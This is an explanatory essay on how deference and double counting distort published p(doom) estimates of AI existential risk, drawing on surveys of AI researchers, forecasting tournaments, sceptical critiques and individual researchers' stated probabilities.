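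Few people have published both their own p(doom) estimate and one that accounts for other people's opinions. The clearest case is from June 2024, when the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton told the research group METR that he personally thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but that he didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. He said an estimate that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" would be 10% to 20%. Their opinions lowered his odds by a factor of at least four. Averaging the 10% to 20% figure with his colleagues' estimates would count the colleagues twice and lose most of what Hinton himself thought. On one public list of about 40 people's p(doom) figures, his is the only entry that gives both numbers.

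Nobody prominent seems to have published both numbers for p(doom) in 2025 or 2026, though one writer came close and explained why he stopped. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, by the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, is a long list of his probabilities. On timelines he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and says so. He prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones, partly because he more often agrees with Lifland in conversation, partly because he can't entirely follow one step in Kokotajlo's argument, and partly for what he calls "cowardly Outside View reasons". (Alexander helped to write *AI 2027*, so a careful listener would have grouped him with the project anyway.)

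Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs able to eliminate humanity will want to. If they don't eliminate it, he gives a 30% chance that humanity's potential will be permanently curtailed in some other way. Together these come to 44%, assuming that such AIs arrive and that any that want to eliminate humanity succeed. He knows he doesn't understand the technical work well and would like to adjust for what others think. But he sees most AI safety specialists on one side and most other AI experts, most ordinary people and common sense on the other, and he gives the two sides about equal weight. His independent impression and his all-things-considered belief are therefore the same, so a reader can pool his estimate with others without adjusting it.

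In a 2026 discussion of timelines on the EA Forum, one participant said that, to avoid starting a cascade of deference, they usually state probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring. They added in a footnote that deferring would make their forecast a bit wider and later. This is roughly what Emrik wanted experts to do.

### Objections

The participant who wrote that footnote also found it hard to separate the two views fully, because their own view came from talking to a wide range of people. Several others have raised the same difficulty, and Lifland's entry for mid-2024 is an example. He knew that other people had influenced him but had no record of how much, so he couldn't have removed their influence from his median.

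An impression that has drifted towards the group's view can still be useful. Suppose 20 people each give one famous forecaster's estimate 30% of the weight in their impressions and 70% in their all-things-considered beliefs, and give the rest to their own judgement. If everyone's errors are independent and equally large, the 20 impressions are equivalent to about five independent ones by the formula for the effective number of estimates, and the 20 all-things-considered beliefs to about 1.2. People can limit the drift by writing down an estimate, with the date and their main reasons, before they ask what anyone else thinks. Someone who has already absorbed the community's view can't do this for p(doom), but can still do it for new questions.

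The complaint that two numbers will confuse people is harder to dismiss. The journalists whom the AI Futures Project corrected had mixed up figures that the group had labelled. Some compared its earlier mode for a milestone, the year it had thought most likely, with a later median. Others took the default forecast on its website for Kokotajlo's, though a note said that it used Lifland's settings. The group accepted that it hadn't displayed some of the relevant figures prominently, and switched the default to Kokotajlo's settings. If reporters can confuse a mode with a median, they can probably confuse an independent impression with an all-things-considered belief, and a writer who wants to alarm readers will be tempted to quote whichever is higher.

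The audience for these numbers has grown. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an online panic broke out in September after millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely calculate the risk of extinction, with estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. Few of those people could have known which figures already included other people's opinions, and most would have had no use for the distinction. A sentence may work better than a pair of numbers. "I'd say it's about even, but most people I respect think it's lower, so I plan as if it were one in six" gives both estimates and shows how they relate. Since the general public won't be combining estimates, people speaking to them could reasonably give only their all-things-considered belief and label it as such.

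The most practical objection is that few people do any of this. The people who wouldn't tell Gaensbauer whom they were deferring to rarely suggested a website he could consult. Benson-Tilsen thought people leave out their sources partly because it takes effort to remember them and partly because they want to sound smart. The timelines survey suggested that people in these communities also gain some standing by claiming an inside view.

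He tried to change the incentive by ranking three kinds of behaviour. He gave most respect to people who do original work and show it publicly, and least to people who defer while pretending not to. He put people who defer and say so in between, calling them "respectable enough". He also asked listeners to treat "I'm deferring" as a good answer. This may matter more than the advice to speakers, because people who expect to lose face will keep hiding their sources. When Emrik listed the people who had changed his timelines, a commenter thanked him and said he wanted to encourage more such comments.

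There seems to be no published test of whether stating two numbers or naming sources reduces double counting. The nearest evidence is from the Bonn experiments, where knowing which estimates overlapped nearly removed the error. That is encouraging for Clarke's remedy, though people at a conference would have to rely on each other's half-remembered sources. Someone could test the remedies by asking half the respondents to a p(doom) poll for a single number, and the other half for both numbers and a source. Each reader would then see one set of answers and estimate how many respondents had judged the question for themselves. If the remedies work, readers of the second set should make more accurate estimates.

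## What double counting shows about the size of the risk

Even if a poll of that kind showed that most respondents had borrowed their p(doom), double counting alone wouldn't show that the danger is smaller than they say. In the example of Nina, Omar and Ruth, a listener who learns that Omar and Ruth were repeating Nina should lower her estimate from 58.7% to 13.6%. The listener shouldn't return to the 5% she started from, because Nina's experiments are as good as they were before anyone quoted her.

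Someone who read Nina's paper and never asked for anyone else's p(doom) has no double counting to correct. Double counting can also make people too optimistic. A listener who was reassured by ten people's low estimates should become more worried when she learns that all ten were quoting the same optimist.

To get from "they copied" to "the risk is lower", the sceptic needs to know what the people who copied had found out for themselves. The earlier example assumed that anyone who studies the question has a 60% chance of finding something worrying if a catastrophe is coming, and a 20% chance if it isn't. On that assumption, three reports of 13.6% could conceal very different evidence:

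| What Omar and Ruth did before saying 13.6% | What the listener should believe |
|---|---|
| Each studied the question and found something worrying | 58.7% |
| Neither studied it, and both repeated Nina's figure | 13.6% |
| Each studied it, found nothing worrying and repeated Nina's figure anyway | 3.8% |

In the last case, the copying hid two reassuring results, each of which should have halved the listener's odds. The sceptic would be right, and the listener should end up less worried than when she started.

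### The sceptics' stronger case

The better sceptical arguments try to show that people in these communities don't voice their doubts. In early 2023 about ten effective altruists published a long anonymous critique of their movement. They argued that members think of ability as a single scale, and so readily trust a few prominent people whom they see as highly intelligent. They said newcomers quickly adopt the received views, often from informal blog posts never meant to be authoritative, and then speak confidently about subjects on which specialists disagree. They also argued that a few closely connected funders pay for most of the work, so people with fundamental criticisms keep quiet to protect their careers. If this is true, the missing estimates are mostly low ones, and a list of p(doom) figures will be too high even after someone has removed the copies.

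The critics relied largely on their own experience. They weren't arguing that the risk is small, since most of them worked on existential risk themselves. They did tell readers how independent their opinions were, saying that each had reached most of the criticisms on their own, while others they spoke to had either thought the same or been "very easily convinced".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact from thousands of small ones and some physics. Nobody has comparable data or theory for AI catastrophe, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think might be too high for several reasons.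 People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. In the AI safety community, a high p(doom) seems to have become a way of showing commitment. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, so people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasters with such a bias could exaggerate the probability of very rare events indefinitely without anyone noticing, whereas a few elections would expose forecasters who all favoured incumbents. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. By their calculation, the two would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of a better score under a standard scoring rule. A forecaster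 with an excellent record could therefore say 1% when the truth is one in a million. This is a good reason to be wary of a p(doom) of 1%. It matters less when choosing between 10% and 50%, because errors of that size show up much sooner, at least on questions whose outcomes become known.

Another of their arguments is weaker. The same scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the top of her range. But she gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the values she considers possible. If she gives equal weight to 1% and 0.01%, she should report about 0.5%, which is close to the top of her range but is also her honest probability.

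Pooling forecasts wouldn't remove a bias that all the forecasters share. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an EA Forum post, criticizes appeals to expert opinion on these grounds. It calls the number of experts who hold a belief "a poor substitute" for evidence when the experts are all prone to the same errors.

All this is good reason to distrust the estimates, but unreliable estimates can be too low as well as too high. One critic complained that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay discusses what might push p(doom) estimates too high but not what might push them too low, and that it treats "unknowable" as "very low". Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the critic asked why governments shouldn't equally want policies that help if the risk is high. Aryeh Englander raised a similar objection in the comments at AI Snake Oil, the blog that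 published the essay. If the forecasts are unreliable, he wrote, nobody can confidently call restrictions on AI unnecessary either.

The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, explains why past data can't settle the matter in the sceptics' favour. Extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply to today's systems, and people are worried about future ones.

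### Pressures in the other direction

Deference can also hold estimates down. In the discussion under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one participant recalled answering an August 2020 survey of researchers in AI alignment and long-term strategy. They had given 65% to outcomes that they expected "a bunch of reputable EAs" to put at 10%, and worried about making themselves or the community look weird. They gave their real figures anyway, believing the survey was anonymous. Someone more cautious, or speaking on the record, might have said 30%.

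People also lower their estimates for good reasons. Geoffrey Hinton went from more than 50% to between 10% and 20% once he took account of what others thought, and anyone with an unusually high impression who follows Lewis's advice will also lower their estimate. People with low impressions will raise theirs, but the mean can still fall. P(doom) estimates tend to be skewed, with many low figures and a few very high ones, so the mean is well above the median. In the latest survey of AI researchers, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. If everyone in such a group moved halfway to the median, the median would stay at 10% but the mean would fall to about 14%.

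Anti-deference, or rejecting a view because of who holds it, can make p(doom) estimates too high or too low. The commenter who described it under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* said that people can also reject whole fields this way, and suggested that effective altruists ignore what cognitive science, the history of technology and national security studies might tell them about when AGI will arrive. If those fields would have been reassuring, ignoring them may have made the community's p(doom) estimates too high.

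Outsiders can do the same to the community. Some people will dismiss a warning because it comes from Yudkowsky, or assume that employees of AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. The second suspicion is reasonable up to a point. According to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged it herself in a recent interview, because an AI company pays her. A listener who doesn't trust her at all should treat her warning as having a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave their estimate unchanged. The warning should make them less worried only if they think employees are more likely to give such warnings when there is no danger than when there is, and distrust alone doesn't imply that.

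Published figures can pull estimates down too. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters earned rewards partly for predicting one another's forecasts. They expect forecasters in any later tournament with the same incentive to move towards the first one's published medians. The medians for extinction caused by AI by 2100 were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasting experts. Copying either median would lower most of the estimates that circulate among effective altruists and rationalists.

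Nobody has measured these downward pressures against the upward ones, so the direction of the overall error is unknown.

### Estimates from outside the communities

Estimates from people who have had less contact with effective altruists and rationalists provide a rough check on the effect of copying. If copying were the main reason for high p(doom) figures, these people should give much lower ones.

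The largest source is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, of researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), respondents to one question estimate how likely it is that advances in AI will one day wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The question has no deadline. In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports a median of 10%.

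The Forecasting Research Institute ran the persuasion tournament from June to October 2022 and surveys a standing panel of AI experts in waves. The tournament included "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The panel's ninth wave closed in June 2026, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results for a global catastrophe that AI directly causes.

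| Who answered, and when | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Extinction or comparable disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts on the panel, May–June 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
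| Attendees of a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The panel's two figures have to be weighted by the likelihood of each scenario to give an overall risk. In *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030 and 28% to slow progress. If the risk in the remaining cases is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is about 4% to 8%. This estimate is rough because it mixes averages with medians, and a commenter thought the announcement had misreported the answers about scenarios.

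The summit attendees and the AI researchers can be compared most directly because they answered almost the same question. The attendees' odds were 1 to 3 and the researchers' were 1 to 9. This threefold difference is no larger than the effect of Nina's single piece of evidence. The superforecasters' estimate is much further from the attendees', but their question covered only extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

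The researchers' median is also sensitive to small changes in their answers. It doubled between the two surveys while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that 51% of respondents gave at least 10% across three versions of the extinction question. If a few in every hundred respondents had answered 5% instead of 10% or more, the median would have fallen below 10%. In the 2023 survey, the share giving at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question, according to the peer-reviewed paper by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart.

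Who replied may also have skewed the figures. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about one in ten people responded. Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer, which would make the figures too high. But Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and journals from which AI Impacts took its names. Another review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field. A public event on AI risk at Harvard shows how far an audience can select itself. Before the discussion began, the median audience member put the risk between 40% and 60%.

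Low estimates may also depend on people acting on the danger. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a low figure because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Their 2% is therefore a poor reason to oppose such rules, since it partly depends on the rules being adopted.

### Have the outsiders read the same things?

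None of these groups is fully independent of the two communities. Of the tournament's experts, 42% had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also gave higher estimates. The meetups may have raised their estimates, people who were already worried may have gone to the meetups, or the experts may have known more about AI. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

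The AI researchers may have copied their estimates from earlier surveys of AI researchers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, Grace notes that every round has attracted a lot of attention and that the paper on the first round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. By December 2024 the 5% median from the previous year had been circulating for months. Someone who had never thought about extinction and had a minute to answer might well have given a figure they half remembered from the news. The idea the researchers were asked about also comes partly from the communities, since it closely resembles Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

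Still, these researchers disagreed more than they would have if they had all copied one figure. A quarter of them said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. The writer Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes from this spread that the field can't agree on anything, which makes it hard for a non-expert to defer to it. The spread also suggests that the field hasn't simply deferred to somebody else. The tournament's participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money for those who succeeded, but few changed their minds. When the institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, many of their disagreements came from views about the world that had little to do with AI.

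The outside estimates weaken the claim that p(doom) is high only because effective altruists and rationalists copy each other. They also give some reason to think the typical figure inside the communities is above what most other informed people would estimate. They can't show which group is closer to the truth.

### What a count of high figures is worth

Most people encounter p(doom) as a list of alarming numbers from impressive people. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no probability, but that week his former colleague Hubinger gave one of more than 10% within the next decade. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says that safety researchers at Anthropic put the chance at more than 10%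 "this decade". The summary attributes Hubinger's estimate to several researchers and shortens its period from ten years to about four.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round study of 272 experts, reports that they gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A loss of 100 billion dollars was enough to count as catastrophic, so these figures aren't estimates of p(doom). The study used the Delphi method, in which participants normally see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Because participants are anonymous, they can't defer to a famous name, but they can still defer to the group, so agreement in the final round is weaker evidence than agreement in the first.

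The most extreme count comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put AI Impacts' extinction question to 241 models from 33 developers. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, including many articles about p(doom) and these surveys. The 241 answers therefore probably contain very little separate judgement, and could simply repeat what people have already written.

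Human lists are better than that, but they depend heavily on how they were compiled. This autumn Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considered absurdly high. SMARTmania reports that Palisade acknowledges the group isn't representative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

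On the latest survey's figures, twelve AI researchers picked at random would all put the risk at 10% or more only about three times in 10,000. But someone looking for twelve worried people in companies with thousands of employees would find them whether 2% or 60% of the staff were worried. The length of a list made that way is therefore almost no evidence of how common the worry is, and even weaker evidence of whether it is justified.

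The list does show that some people who know these systems well give high estimates, which should matter to anyone who had assumed that nobody serious did. It may also reflect evidence that outsiders can't get elsewhere, because employees have seen unreleased models and internal safety work. An outsider who listens to Irving's reasons might learn something that changes her mind. Hearing that others agree with him should affect her view much less, unless they have seen something he hasn't.
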